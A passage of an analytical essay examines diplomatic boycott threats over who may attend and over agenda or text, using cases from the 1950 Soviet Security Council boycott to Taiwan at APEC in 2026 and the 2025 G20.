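In the summit example, a host that can manage without the guest refuses the guest's full demand, but both sides prefer meeting half of it to a boycott. The host can do that when the guest wants a longer session or a stronger paragraph. When the dispute is over whether a government may attend, the host can only invite it or not. It therefore refuses the demand, and the guest stays away, although both would have gained from a compromise.

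Political scientists call a prize like this indivisible. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that few prizes are, since one side can usually compensate the other with something else, or the two can take turns. Diplomats have found ways to divide seats too, but these take time to arrange, and the host has to settle the guest list before the summit starts. Negotiators can argue over a text until the summit's last night.

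A seat also matters beyond the meeting itself, because a government that sits behind a country's nameplate can cite this at the next meeting as evidence that others accept it as that country's government. More than two parties care who is invited, so if a host invites one government to please a second, a third may stay away.

### The Soviet boycott of the Security Council, 1950

When the Communists won China's civil war in 1949, the defeated Nationalists moved to Taiwan but kept China's permanent seat on the UN Security Council, held by their ambassador, Tsiang Tingfu. On 7 January 1950 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinsky, met the Communist leader, Mao Zedong, in Moscow and proposed that Beijing send the Council a protest against Tsiang. If it did and Tsiang remained, the Soviet Union would refuse to attend, as Mao (1950) reported in *Telegram, Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai and CCP CC*.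 Mao agreed immediately. Moscow had therefore suggested the protest that it then cited as grounds for its boycott.

Three days later the Soviet representative, Yakov Malik, demanded that the Council exclude Tsiang and said he would take no part in its work until it did. Tsiang, who was the Council's president that month, postponed the vote, and Malik walked out. Malik came back to argue his case, but on 13 January his motion failed, with three votes in favour (the Soviet Union, India and Yugoslavia), six against and two abstentions. He then declared that his government would not recognise any decision taken with Tsiang's participation, and left again, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council to the General Assembly* (1950).

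The demand had a better chance than that vote suggests. It needed seven of the eleven votes, and Britain and Norway, which had both recognised the Communist government, had abstained rather than voted against it. The United States said it would not treat its own opposing vote as a veto and would accept the decision of any seven members. But Austin (1950), the American representative at the UN, reported that the British delegation had instructions to abstain until seven members had recognised Beijing. Tsiang also told the Americans that he would claim a veto if the seven did not include the United States.

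Some officials took the threat very seriously. In late January Trygve Lie, the UN's Secretary-General, told American diplomats that the Soviet Union might leave for good unless the members settled the question within four to six weeks. He feared that it would then set up a rival organisation covering 700 to 800 million people, though he admitted he had no evidence for this, according to Gross (1950), Austin's deputy. Lie hoped that Cuba and Ecuador would supply the sixth and seventh votes for Beijing, but the Americans told him he was being hasty. The French ambassador, Jean Chauvel, had advised Paris to go slowly on substantive UN business to avoid giving Moscow a pretext for staying out.

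The walkout may have made those votes harder to win. France and Egypt had both voted against the motion and complained in the January debate that members had a duty to attend. If either had changed its vote in February, it would have looked as if it were rewarding the boycott.

For five months Moscow lost little by its absence. From February to April the Council's meetings dealt mostly with the dispute between India and Pakistan. On 25 June, North Korea invaded the South. The Council met that day and voted nine to none to call on the North to withdraw. On 27 June it voted seven to one to recommend that UN members help South Korea repel the attack, and on 7 July it set up a military command under the United States, as the United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1950* records. A Soviet veto could have stopped all three resolutions. The second passed with the minimum seven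 votes, one of them Tsiang's.

A veto would probably not have kept the United States out of the war, since President Harry Truman had already ordered air and naval forces to support the South before the vote on 27 June, but it would have denied him the UN's authority. Moscow claimed that the Council could not give that authority without the Soviet Union and the government it recognized as China's, and Gromyko, the deputy foreign minister, repeated this to the American ambassador after the invasion. The boycott's power depended on other governments accepting that argument, and most did not.

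Malik returned on 1 August, when the presidency passed to him by alphabetical rotation, and first ruled that Tsiang could not take part. The Council overruled him by eight votes to three, with the same three members in the minority as in January, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council to the General Assembly* (1951). This time he stayed, and on 6 September he vetoed an American draft condemning North Korea that nine members supported. Before the return, Kirk (1950), the American ambassador in Moscow, had described it as a tactical retreat, with the presidency as a way to save face. He also thought that the war had drawn attention away from the Chinese seat, which made the demand easier to drop. Beijing did not get the seat until 1971.

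### What did Stalin want?

Historians disagree about why the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, gave up his veto for so long. When the Czechoslovak leader, Klement Gottwald, questioned the decision, Stalin (1950), in *Letter from Filipov [Stalin] to Soviet Ambassador in Prague*, gave him four reasons. He said he had wanted to show solidarity with the new China, to expose the folly of American policy towards it, to make the Council's decisions illegitimate, and to give Washington a free hand to "commit more foolishness". He added with satisfaction that the Americans were now stuck in Korea and distracted from Europe.

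In *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War*, Kim and Stueck draw opposite conclusions from this letter. Donggil Kim takes it largely at face value. He argues that Stalin wanted the United States, and eventually China, entangled in Korea because this would postpone a third world war and give him time to strengthen his hold on eastern Europe. Kim thinks Stalin had little need to invent excuses, since North Korea was still winning when he wrote the letter.

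William Stueck thinks Stalin was reassuring a nervous ally. In April Stalin had told the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, that the Americans were unlikely to intervene and stressed the need for a quick victory, which suggests that he hoped to keep them out. Stueck also points out that Stalin himself decided in late June against returning to the Council, overriding his top aides, and so had a mistake to explain. Stalin may have feared that returning would bring a direct clash with the United States, or wanted to show that the UN was powerless even without him. Ilya Gaiduk, in a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *The Lost Battle*, puts most weight on Stalin's third reason. The Soviet leaders believed that their absence would strip the Council of its legitimacy, and they miscalculated.

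These accounts are easier to reconcile if the boycott involved two decisions, one to begin it in January and one not to end it in June. Vyshinsky offered Mao the walkout in early January, and historians usually date Stalin's approval of the invasion to April, so a plan to trap the Americans in Korea is a poor explanation of why the boycott began. Such a plan could still explain why Stalin did not end it in June. The letter dates the Soviet withdrawal to 27 June, which blurs the two decisions. Gaiduk's explanation fits January well, as does Stalin's wish to please Mao. The evidence about June is thinner, but Stueck's reading seems more likely, because Stalin sent Malik back after only five more weeks.

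The wish to please Mao also helps to explain why the threat was believable. The US State Department (1950) suspected that Moscow saw the walkouts as a "foolproof" way to win favour with the Chinese Communists. A government that makes a demand on a friend's behalf can earn gratitude by staying away even if the others refuse, so it has less reason to back down. But the friend may get nothing else from the boycott. Reams (1950), an American diplomat in Belgrade, reported that the Yugoslav newspaper Borba had asked what use the Soviet absence was to the Chinese people.

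### The Syria conference, 2014

The UN had called a peace conference on Syria's civil war for 22 January 2014 in Montreux, Switzerland. The Syrian National Coalition, the main opposition body in exile, voted to attend only four days before the conference, and dozens of its members stayed away from the vote. On 19 January Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, announced that he had invited Iran, which was helping the Syrian government fight the war. The Coalition said it would withdraw unless he took back the invitation.

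Without the Coalition, Ban would have had a peace conference with only one of the two warring sides. Iran's absence mattered less, at least on the opening day, although a settlement Iran opposed would have been hard to carry out. The Coalition also had something to lose, because the United States and other governments that supported it had spent months pressing it to attend and would have been angry if it had stayed away.

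The threat was still credible because the Coalition was so divided. One of its largest blocs, the Syrian National Council, quit over the decision to attend, and the Coalition's leaders might have lost many more supporters if they had also sat down with Iran. Their assurance that they would attend if Iran was excluded was just as strong, because they had voted to go before Ban invited Iran. Withdrawing the invitation would restore the conference they had already accepted.

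Ban withdrew Iran's invitation on 20 January, about a day after announcing it, and the Coalition came. But the Coalition's boycott threat was not the only pressure on him. Washington said Iran should attend only if it publicly endorsed the 2012 Geneva communiqué, which called for a transitional government formed by mutual consent. Ban said Iran's foreign minister had privately assured him that Iran accepted this basis for the talks. Iran then publicly refused any preconditions, and Ban's spokesman gave this as the reason for withdrawing the invitation.

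American pressure might have been enough without the Coalition's threat. The United States was one of the conference's sponsors and had insisted on the same condition for months, and Ban's stated reason matched its demand more closely than it matched the Coalition's. The threat seems less likely to have worked without American support. If the United States had wanted Iran there, it could have put pressure on the Coalition, which depended on it, instead of on Ban. The threat probably explains why the dispute was settled so quickly. With the opposition ready to stay away, Washington and the UN could not leave the question open until the conference had begun.

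It also mattered that no indispensable participant threatened to boycott the conference on Iran's behalf. Russia, the other main sponsor, had wanted Iran to attend. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the withdrawal of the invitation a mistake, but not a catastrophe, and went to Montreux. If he had made Russia's attendance depend on Iran's, Ban would have faced two boycott threats and could not have met both demands.

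The victory did not last. The talks ended in mid-February without progress, and when the outside powers met in Vienna in October 2015 to discuss Syria, they invited Iran but neither Syrian side.

### The Summit of the Americas, 2022

In May 2022 Mexico's president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, said he would not attend the Summit of the Americas in Los Angeles the following month unless the United States invited every country in the region. Washington wanted to exclude Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela because they were not democracies. López Obrador said that if it did, he would send his foreign minister, Marcelo Ebrard, instead.

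The demand was clear and came from a president, but the boycott was only partial. López Obrador named his replacement in advance, so the Americans knew that Mexico would still attend. Missing a photograph with the president of the neighbour whose help they most needed on migration would embarrass them, but they would still get the help. Inviting the three governments would have done President Joe Biden more political damage, since senators from both parties strongly opposed any welcome for Cuba's leaders.

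López Obrador had little to lose either. His supporters liked to see him stand up to Washington, and non-intervention is an old principle of Mexican diplomacy. On 6 June the White House confirmed that it would not invite the three, and he announced the same day that he would not attend. Ebrard went to Los Angeles, where Mexico joined the summit's declaration on migration. In July Biden received López Obrador at the White House.

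This threat was credible because López Obrador could easily carry it out, but it was ineffective because Biden could easily put up with it. A threat to keep Mexico out of the migration declaration would have worried the Americans more, but it would have been harder to believe because Mexico wanted things from that negotiation too.

The presidents of Bolivia, Guatemala, Honduras and El Salvador also stayed away, which might have helped him, though they did not all do so for the same reason. Caribbean governments had talked of a joint boycott, but most of their leaders came. Argentina's president attended and used his speech to criticise the exclusions.

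In mid-May, between the threat and the summit, the Biden administration loosened some limits on flights and remittances to Cuba. This could have been a concession on another subject, of the kind Fearon suggests when the thing in dispute cannot be divided. But officials had been reviewing Cuba policy since the previous year, and if the change was meant to bring López Obrador to Los Angeles, he still did not attend.

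In an earlier dispute at the same summits, the excluded country was eventually invited. Ecuador's president boycotted the 2012 meeting in Colombia because Cuba was not there, and many other governments said they would not accept another summit without it. Panama, the next host, invited Cuba to the 2015 summit. The demand had far broader support than López Obrador's, and Panama had no quarrel with Cuba. The United States had also announced in December 2014 that it would restore relations with Cuba, so the boycott only partly explains the invitation.

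### Taiwan at APEC, 2001 and 2026

APEC is one of the few international bodies that both China and Taiwan belong to. Because China objects to Taiwan's president attending the summits, Taiwan chooses an envoy to go instead. For the 2001 summit in Shanghai, it wanted to send Li Yuan-tsu, a former vice-president. Beijing, as host, insisted on someone with an economic background. Taiwan refused to pick anyone else and missed the leaders' meeting.

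Taiwan lost a rare chance to meet other leaders, while its absence did the others very little harm. The summit came weeks after the attacks of 11 September, and most attention was on terrorism and the first meeting between President George W. Bush and China's president, Jiang Zemin. Beijing did not give way, and Taiwan returned the next year, in Mexico, with a different envoy. Yet when China next hosted, in 2014, Taiwan's envoy was a former vice-president, Vincent Siew. Relations were much better by then, as The Japan News' *Taiwan Must Be Allowed Equal Participation When China Hosts APEC, US Says* (2025) reports. China had apparently objected in 2001 less to the envoy's former title than to the government sending him.

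Taiwan tried to settle the terms of its attendance early for the next APEC summit in China, in Shenzhen in November 2026. APEC's members choose hosts by consensus, so China needed the others' agreement when it offered in 2024 to host. Taiwan had misgivings, partly because new Chinese guidelines allowed the death penalty in extreme cases for supporters of Taiwanese independence. A Taiwanese security official said the consensus on China as host meant Beijing had made promises in response to those concerns, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Apec representative says no handshake or dialogue with China's Xi* (2024). Swissinfo's *Taiwán pide a China garantizar su participación segura y en igualdad* (2025) reports that, according to Taipei, China promised in writing to protect all delegates and let them enter and leave freely.

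Once China had secured the 2026 APEC summit, the other members had less to bargain with. In November 2025 Beijing said that Taiwan's participation must comply with the "one China" principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, complained that China had added conditions and broken its written commitment to equal participation, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China's harder stance toward Taiwan may impact 'equal participation' in 2026 APEC* (2025). The US State Department supported him, saying that China had affirmed equal participation in its offer to host.

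Taiwan came close to making a threat only once. China had emailed the invitation instead of having an official deliver it, and on 3 November 2026 Taiwan's premier, Cho Jung-tai, said his government was seeking a formal one and was in no hurry to decide whether to send anyone, according to Soha's *Nhân vật sừng sỏ xuất hiện tại APEC* (2026). Eight days later, in one statement, his government named Stan Shih, founder of the computer maker Acer, as its envoy and asked Beijing for a written guarantee of "equality, dignity and security", The Straits Times' *Taiwan appoints Acer founder as APEC envoy* (2026) reported.

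Taipei requested the guarantee without threatening to boycott if it was refused. If it had wanted to use its attendance as leverage, it would have waited for the guarantee before naming its envoy. Instead, it promised to demand an immediate correction, while taking part in the summit, if China treated its delegation unfairly, according to the Hindustan Times' *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'*.

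China does not appear to have given the new guarantee. Its foreign ministry replied that Taiwan's representatives could attend "as normal" if they followed the one-China principle and APEC's existing rules and customs, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'* (2026). A Chinese spokesman gave much the same answer on 18 November, the day Shih flew to Shenzhen, according to the newspaper's *Taiwan's APEC envoy says he will speak with other members*.

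Shih attended on roughly the usual terms, under the name "Chinese Taipei". At the leaders' meeting he sat in alphabetical order, between the leaders of Singapore and Thailand. Where no such rule applied, the hosts put him in the back corner of the group photograph and gave his delegation a table in the last row of the banquet. He still shook hands twice with President Xi Jinping and spoke with the leaders of 13 members. His delegation called the treatment not entirely satisfactory but acceptable, NOWnews' *兩天兩度握手習近平！施振榮再握川普、普丁 APEC落幕今晚返台* (2026) reported. Back home, Shih said that Taiwan had taken part on an equal footing, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán asegura que participó "en pie de igualdad" en la cumbre APEC* (2026).

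Taiwan was probably right not to threaten a boycott. By staying away, it would have lost one of its few chances to meet so many leaders, and China might have welcomed its absence. Taiwan's 2001 boycott showed that it could stay away, but that was 25 years earlier, under a different president, and it had won nothing. Support from other members gave Taiwan better leverage and may have kept China from treating Shih worse, although China may never have intended to.

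### Where the great powers stood

| Dispute | Who made the demand | Position of the great powers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council, 1950 | Soviet Union | The Soviet Union demanded it, the United States opposed it | Refused; Soviet boycott for over six months |
| Syria conference, 2014 | Syrian National Coalition | The United States wanted Iran out unless it met a condition, Russia wanted it in | Granted within about a day |
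| Summit of the Americas, 2022 | Mexico | The United States, as host, opposed it | Refused; president stayed away |
| APEC, 2001 | Taiwan | China, as host, opposed it | Refused; Taiwan missed the summit |
| APEC, 2026 | Taiwan, without a clear threat | China, as host, opposed it; the United States supported equal participation | No new written guarantee, but Taiwan attended |

Only one threat succeeded outright, and in that case the United States wanted much the same thing as the threatener and the other great power did not insist on the opposite. In the other cases, a great power opposed the demand and could hold the meeting anyway. The Soviet Union did not get its way even though it was a great power, because by boycotting it gave up its veto, the one right that made it hard to ignore.

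Threats to boycott over who is invited may succeed more often than the table suggests, especially before invitations go out. This is because a host can quietly drop a name from a draft guest list, leaving no public dispute to study.

### How diplomats divide a seat

A seat at a negotiation can include presence in the room, a name to be listed under, a rank, a right to speak, a vote and some recognition. Diplomats usually settle disputes over who may attend by granting some of these and withholding others.

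Lie tried to separate seating a government from recognising it. In March 1950 he circulated a legal memorandum arguing that UN bodies should ask which government actually controlled the country and could carry out the duties of membership. A state could then vote to seat Beijing without recognising it, which Lie hoped would appeal to the Latin American members. Tsiang protested that recognition and representation were naturally linked. Gross had already warned that an interpretation adopted for the Security Council would also apply to the Trusteeship Council. The proposal did not win over enough members, because a compromise needed them to accept that voting to seat a government did not imply recognising it.

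Another method is to let a party speak without giving it a seat. In September 1950 the Security Council voted to invite a representative of Beijing to its discussion of a complaint about Taiwan, and he addressed the Council in November while Tsiang kept China's place. Observer status makes this arrangement permanent. The Palestine Liberation Organization became an observer at the UN General Assembly in 1974, with the right to take part but not to vote.

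A neutral name lets a party attend without settling the dispute over its status or name. Taiwan has been "Chinese Taipei" in APEC since 1991. Greece objected to the name Macedonia, so in 1993 the UN admitted that country as "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". It was seated under T, for "the", because either F or M would have favoured one side. Similarly, a separate statement on Pax Silica let Taiwan associate itself with a document without settling its status.

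Separate rooms help when the parties will not meet as equals. At the Syria talks in 2014, the UN mediator, Lakhdar Brahimi, first met the two delegations separately. When they did share a room, they spoke to him and not to each other. Seating arrangements can serve the same purpose. In late 1968 South Vietnam objected to peace talks in Paris at which the National Liberation Front, the communist-led movement fighting it, would count as a separate party. After weeks of argument over the shape of the table, the parties agreed in January 1969 on a round one without flags or nameplates. This allowed North Vietnam to say that there were four delegations while the Americans said that there were two sides.

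None of this helps much when the objection is to a party's presence on any terms. Cuba's government would not have been welcome in Los Angeles under any name. The party may also reject a lesser role. Two weeks before the Montreux conference, US Secretary of State John Kerry suggested that Iran might contribute from the sidelines, and Iran rejected the idea as beneath its dignity.

Even a compromise that both sides accept settles only the issues they thought to include. China and Taiwan have used the name "Chinese Taipei" for 35 years, but in that time they have argued over the envoy's career, how the invitation was delivered and what "equal" means. A member that fears similar disputes over its own attendance should ask for detailed terms before it agrees to the host, because the host still needs its consent at that point.

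## What happens when the dispute is over the agenda or the text?

Negotiators can divide an agenda or a text more easily than a seat, so disputes over an agenda or a text should end in compromise more often. Two of the four cases below did. France stayed away from the European Communities for seven months in 1965–66 and returned after a settlement that both sides could call a success. In 2007 the EU threatened to skip President George W. Bush's climate meetings, then accepted a footnote as a compromise. Neither the Soviet Union, which walked out of missile talks in 1983, nor the United States, which boycotted the 2025 G20 summit, got what it had asked for.

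### France's empty chair, 1965–1966

In 1965, France was one of six members of the European Economic Community. Under the Community's founding treaty, the Treaty of Rome, the members' ministers would decide vital matters such as grain prices and trade accords by majority vote from 1 January 1966. President Charles de Gaulle did not want the other members to be able to outvote France and undo what it had won, especially for its farmers.

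The quarrel began over money. In March 1965 the European Commission, the Community's executive, proposed a package that combined a European farm fund, independent revenue for the Community and more budgetary power for the European Parliament. France wanted only the farm fund. The existing arrangement for farm payments was about to expire, and the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, insisted that the other members had promised to replace it by 1 July. Italy, West Germany and the Netherlands refused to separate the three parts. According to *Spanning the River* (van Middelaar, 2008), Couve warned on 30 June that without a farm deal there would be "no Community". The deadline passed that night, and on 6 July de Gaulle recalled his representatives from Brussels.

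Couve's warning was too vague to count as a boycott threat, and nobody had expected France to leave. France made its main demand afterwards. In private de Gaulle called the farm dispute an "unexpected pretext", because he wanted to stop majority voting. He attacked majority voting in public on 9 September, and on 20 October Couve told the French parliament that a farm deal was no longer enough and that France wanted a "comprehensive revision" of the treaty. In under four months the demand had grown from a funding rule to a revised treaty, and that kind of growth makes other governments doubt an assurance.

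De Gaulle had told his ministers that every session without France would be invalid. The other five governments met anyway on 13 July, as the Community's Council of Ministers, and declared the meeting lawful. France weakened its claim by approving their decisions in writing. But these decisions were routine, and van Middelaar notes that the five took no weighty ones while France was absent.

In late October the Five offered France a way back by inviting it to a special Council meeting without the Commission, whose ambitions had annoyed the French government. But they stated publicly that any solution had to respect the treaties. They also signed a secret pact not to change the Treaty of Rome, and showed it to the French. This blocked de Gaulle's plan to settle with each government separately.

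By then the boycott was hurting de Gaulle at home. France was to elect a president in December, and farmers, about a fifth of the electorate, feared for their subsidies. Their largest federation called for a vote against him. He had expected to win outright in the first round but got only 44%. Before the second round, which he won with 55%, he signalled that France would accept the invitation.

The six foreign ministers met twice in Luxembourg in January 1966. France wanted a guarantee that the others would never outvote a country on a matter of vital national importance, and the Five would not put a veto in writing. The text they agreed on 29 January, known as the Luxembourg compromise, has four points:

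- When very important interests are at stake, the ministers will try "within a reasonable time" to find a solution that all can adopt.
- France considers that in such cases the discussion must continue until everyone agrees.
- The six governments disagree about what should happen if they fail to reach full agreement.
- This disagreement does not prevent the Community from resuming its work.

Both sides could claim victory. De Gaulle told his government that France would "remain sovereign", while the ministers of the Five told their parliaments that the treaty was intact. The Dutch minister, Joseph Luns, called the outcome a draw. Pierre Werner, the Luxembourg prime minister who chaired the meetings, similarly wrote in memoirs quoted in CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)* that the compromise had made it possible to move forward when two viewpoints were "head to head".

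France formally lost, since majority voting had begun on schedule on 1 January, but it got most of what it wanted in practice. According to most textbooks, governments used the compromise as a veto from 1966, which slowed European decisions well into the 1980s. French and British politicians still treated it as valid in the 1990s, although some Community lawyers insisted that it had never existed in law.

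Van Middelaar objects to reducing the compromise to a veto. He argues that it kept the Six together past the date when majority voting was due to begin, and that the Community came out stronger. He also points out that none of the governments wanted to vote on everything, because each knew it might be outvoted one day. The ministers might therefore have avoided many votes even without the boycott. But a habit of caution protects a government less than a rule it can invoke, and France had shown what it might do if the others ignored its view.

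The Commission lost most. Its package was dead, and France later secured the departure of its president, Walter Hallstein.

### The Soviet walkout, 1983

In December 1979 NATO decided to begin deploying 572 American missiles in western Europe by the end of 1983, unless the superpowers first agreed to cut the Soviet SS-20 missiles aimed at the region. Just before talks on these intermediate-range weapons opened in Geneva in November 1981, President Ronald Reagan proposed what became known as the zero option. The United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled the ones it already had, as *Soviet-American and Soviet-Chinese Relations under Y.V. Andropov* describes. Moscow would not accept any new American missiles.

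The chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva, but their superiors did not approve it, according to American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*.

Time's *A Soviet Walkout* reported that on 26 October 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, threatened to leave the talks if deployment began on schedule. The threat was complete, and it came with an offer to cut the SS-20s aimed at western Europe from 243 to about 140, and to stop adding to those in Asia, if NATO cancelled all its missiles.

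Andropov was speaking mainly to West Germany. Its parliament, the Bundestag, was about to vote on accepting the missiles, and there were large protests against them. Soviet negotiators could have walked out on 16 November, the day after Britain announced the arrival of its first cruise missiles. Instead, they scheduled another session for 23 November, the day after the Bundestag vote. If the Bundestag had rejected the missiles, they would not have needed to walk out.

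The Bundestag voted 286 to 226 to accept the missiles, and American aircraft delivered the first nine within a day. The last Geneva session took 25 minutes. According to Time, Kvitsinsky said that his side was "discontinuing the present round" and could not agree on a date for another.

In *Statement of Y.V. Andropov* (1983), Andropov declared further Soviet participation "impossible". He ended a moratorium on Soviet deployments in Europe, sped up preparations to station missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and announced new deployments at sea. He made returning conditional on NATO going back to the situation before its own deployments.

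The Soviet threat to walk out was credible but ineffective. Nobody in Washington seems to have thought it was a bluff. On the day of the walkout, Reagan said that he was not surprised, that he could not believe it would be permanent, and that the United States would resume talks whenever the Soviets wanted (Reagan Library, 1983).

The Soviet Union could prevent a treaty, but NATO had already decided what it would do without one and did not need Soviet consent to do it. The walkout therefore left NATO with the result it had planned for. When judging such a threat, what the other side can do if the talks stop matters more than whether the talks can continue.

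*Superpower Diplomacy* argues that after the Bundestag vote the Soviet leaders had to carry out their threat to walk out or lose credibility. It also describes the walkout as a sign of paralysis in an ageing leadership. Both could be true, because a public ultimatum removes the need for a new decision, which may suit leaders who find decisions difficult.

Waiting was worse for Moscow than for Washington, because NATO would keep adding missiles for the next five years. Time reported that American officials expected the Soviets back within months, both for this reason and because they thought Moscow would get better terms from Reagan before the 1984 election than after it. The Soviets did return, but talks restarted only in March 1985, according to ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016). By then Reagan had been re-elected and the American missiles were still in Europe, so Moscow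 had dropped its condition. The new talks also covered long-range and space weapons, so Moscow could present them as a new negotiation.

The treaty that Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987 eliminated all of both sides' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Andropov had proposed keeping about 140 SS-20s aimed at western Europe in return for no American missiles there. The treaty removed the American missiles, as he had demanded, but it also eliminated the SS-20s. This was close to the zero option of 1981 and, if anything, went further.

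Gorbachev had different priorities from Andropov, so the walkout does not deserve credit for the treaty. The failure of the threat may still have helped. *Superpower Diplomacy* argues that neither side had enough reason to compromise while protests might stop the deployment. Once the missiles had arrived, Moscow could get them removed only by giving up its own.

Of the four cases, this one is the most like arms control for AI. If two rival powers suspended talks on military AI, both could keep developing and deploying it, and the one that expected to gain more from the delay would have less reason to concede.

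### The European threat at Bali, 2007

In December 2007, almost 190 countries met in Bali to agree on a "road map" for negotiating a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty whose first targets expired in 2012. The EU wanted the text to mention that industrialised countries should cut their emissions by 25–40% below 1990 levels by 2020. The figures would not have been binding, but the United States, Canada, Japan and Russia objected that including them would prejudge the negotiations.

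The EU could hardly threaten to walk out of the Bali climate talks, because it wanted an agreement there more than the United States did. But Bush had started a separate series of meetings for the largest economies, and the next was due in Honolulu at the end of January. Many governments suspected him of trying to take climate negotiations out of the UN. *Bush climate talks in trouble* (Steven, 2007) described a boycott of these meetings as one of the EU's few sources of leverage.

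The threat grew over about a day. The French environment minister reportedly told the head of the American delegation, Paula Dobriansky, that France would not host a later meeting in Paris unless the United States accepted the 25–40% range. Reports followed that Germany might stay away from Honolulu, and then that the whole EU might. On 13 December, Germany's environment minister, Sigmar Gabriel, said, "No result in Bali means no Major Economies Meeting." He called this "the clear position of the EU", according to The New York Sun's *EU Threatens To Boycott Bush Climate Talks*.

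The EU's threat was not very clear. Reuters' *EU threatens boycott of U.S. climate talks* reported that Humberto Rosa of Portugal, the EU's chief negotiator, said the Honolulu meeting would be "meaningless" after a failure in Bali. That sounds more like a warning than a threat, and Rosa also denied that the EU was blackmailing anyone. Other officials said only that they might not attend. The demand was equally vague. Some Europeans wanted the figures in the text, while others asked for a "substantial" agreement. DW's *EU Gets Tough on US* (2007) reported that Gabriel said any result had to refer to the scientific evidence for cuts.

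Overnight on 14 December the Indonesian chair, Rachmat Witoelar, proposed a compromise. The negotiators removed the figures from the text and added a footnote to the preamble citing the pages of a UN scientific report that contained them. The Los Angeles Times' *Climate talks stumble with deal in sight* reported that Gabriel and the chief American negotiator, Harlan Watson, both called the compromise something "we can live with".

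The EU did not carry out its threat. European delegations went to Honolulu, although France and Germany did not send their environment ministers, according to DPA's *US brings big polluters together after tough Bali talks*. Many other countries also sent lower-ranking officials, so the ministers' absence may not have been a protest. France hosted the next meeting in Paris that April.

Accounts differ on who gave way. DPA reported that Europe's "gamble" had secured American agreement to the road map. Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Climate change* (2008) described the removal of the figures as a concession to the United States. The second account fits the text better. The threat may have helped secure the footnote, because Washington had resisted any mention of the range, but the footnote gave the EU much less than half of what it had asked for.

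The more dramatic American retreat came on the last day, over a different issue. India wanted the text to link action by developing countries to technology and money from rich ones. Dobriansky rejected this, delegates booed, and a delegate from Papua New Guinea told the United States to lead or get out of the way. Minutes later, Dobriansky accepted India's proposal. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–15 December 2007* (2007) attributes the reversal to public pressure in the hall and, reportedly, phone calls involving Washington. It does not connect the reversal to Honolulu.

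The EU did get its figures into another document. Countries that had joined the Kyoto Protocol were negotiating separately in Bali, without the United States, which had never ratified it. Their conclusions stated that industrialised countries would need to cut emissions by 25–40% to reach the lowest levels that scientists had studied. Only Canada and Russia opposed this wording at the final session. The absence of the United States from that group did more to help the EU get its text adopted than the EU's threat to stay away from Honolulu.

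The EU could back down easily because its demand was vague. Gabriel had asked for a reference to the science, and a footnote counted as one. If he had insisted on printed figures, he would have had to choose between boycotting Honolulu and admitting defeat.

### The G20 in Johannesburg, 2025

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. It has no permanent secretariat, and a different member chairs it each year. South Africa chaired it in 2025 and held the first G20 leaders' summit in Africa, in Johannesburg on 22 and 23 November. President Donald Trump did not attend and kept his officials away. He cited false claims that South Africa was persecuting its white Afrikaner minority, and his administration also opposed the summit's themes of solidarity, equality and sustainability.

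The boycott itself was nearly unconditional, since the United States did not offer to attend if South Africa changed its programme. It made a demand only on 15 November, when it said in a diplomatic note that it would not join the summit or its preparatory talks and that it opposed any document presented as a G20 consensus. It would accept only a statement issued by South Africa in its own name as chair, according to BusinessTech's *United States sends a stern warning to South Africa* (2025).

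South Africa had little reason to comply. The United States had already said it was not coming, so it could not reward a concession by attending. It had already put a 30% tariff on South African exports and could still punish the country in other ways, but the note did not link any new penalty to the declaration. Chrispin Phiri, a spokesman for the foreign ministry, called the American position "coercion by absentia" and replied that the United States had lost its say over the conclusions by staying away.

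Other members had to decide which reading of consensus to accept. Brazil strongly supported a declaration. One European official said their country would accept either a joint declaration or a chair's summary, so the outcome was uncertain. Argentina, a close ally of Trump, objected to references to climate finance and climate accords.

The leaders adopted a declaration of 122 paragraphs, on subjects including climate resilience and debt. Klomegah (2026) reports that Argentina, which had sent a minister, later said it had not joined the declaration. The American demand had failed, but attendance at the summit suffered, although it is hard to know how much the boycott contributed. Only 67% of members sent their head of state or government, the lowest share in the group's history, according to Diario Las Américas' *Cumbre del G20 en Doral*. China's president, Xi Jinping, was among those who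 sent someone else.

The United States also lost little by boycotting, because it took over the chair in December. It then dropped most of South Africa's development agenda and replaced it with deregulation, energy supply and AI, according to Mereja's *AU G20 seat* (2026). A government has less to lose by missing a meeting whose agenda it dislikes if it will soon write the agenda itself.

### South Africa's exclusion from Miami

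Days after the Johannesburg summit, Trump announced that South Africa would not receive an invitation to the next one, in Miami. He repeated his claims about white South Africans and complained about the handover of the G20 presidency. News Ghana's *Trump Bars South Africa from Miami G20 Summit* (2025) explains that South Africa had refused to let President Cyril Ramaphosa hand over to a junior American official at the summit, and had completed the formalities at its foreign ministry instead. Trump did not name the declaration as a reason, so the exclusion is weak evidence that he was punishing South Africa for adopting it.

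The United States also kept South Africa out of the year's other G20 meetings and invited Poland, which is not a member, to participate fully. In January 2026 South Africa stepped back from the group's activities for the rest of the American G20 presidency.

Several members objected to South Africa's exclusion. The chairperson of the African Union Commission, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, condemned it in April. In September the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, raised it with US Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Lavrov argued that the chair uses an invitation only to tell a member when and where to come, and has no power to withhold it. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said in October that South Africa was a member just as the African Union was. China's clearest dispute with the American chair was over a text. Mereja reports that China withheld support from four paragraphs of the finance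 ministers' statement.

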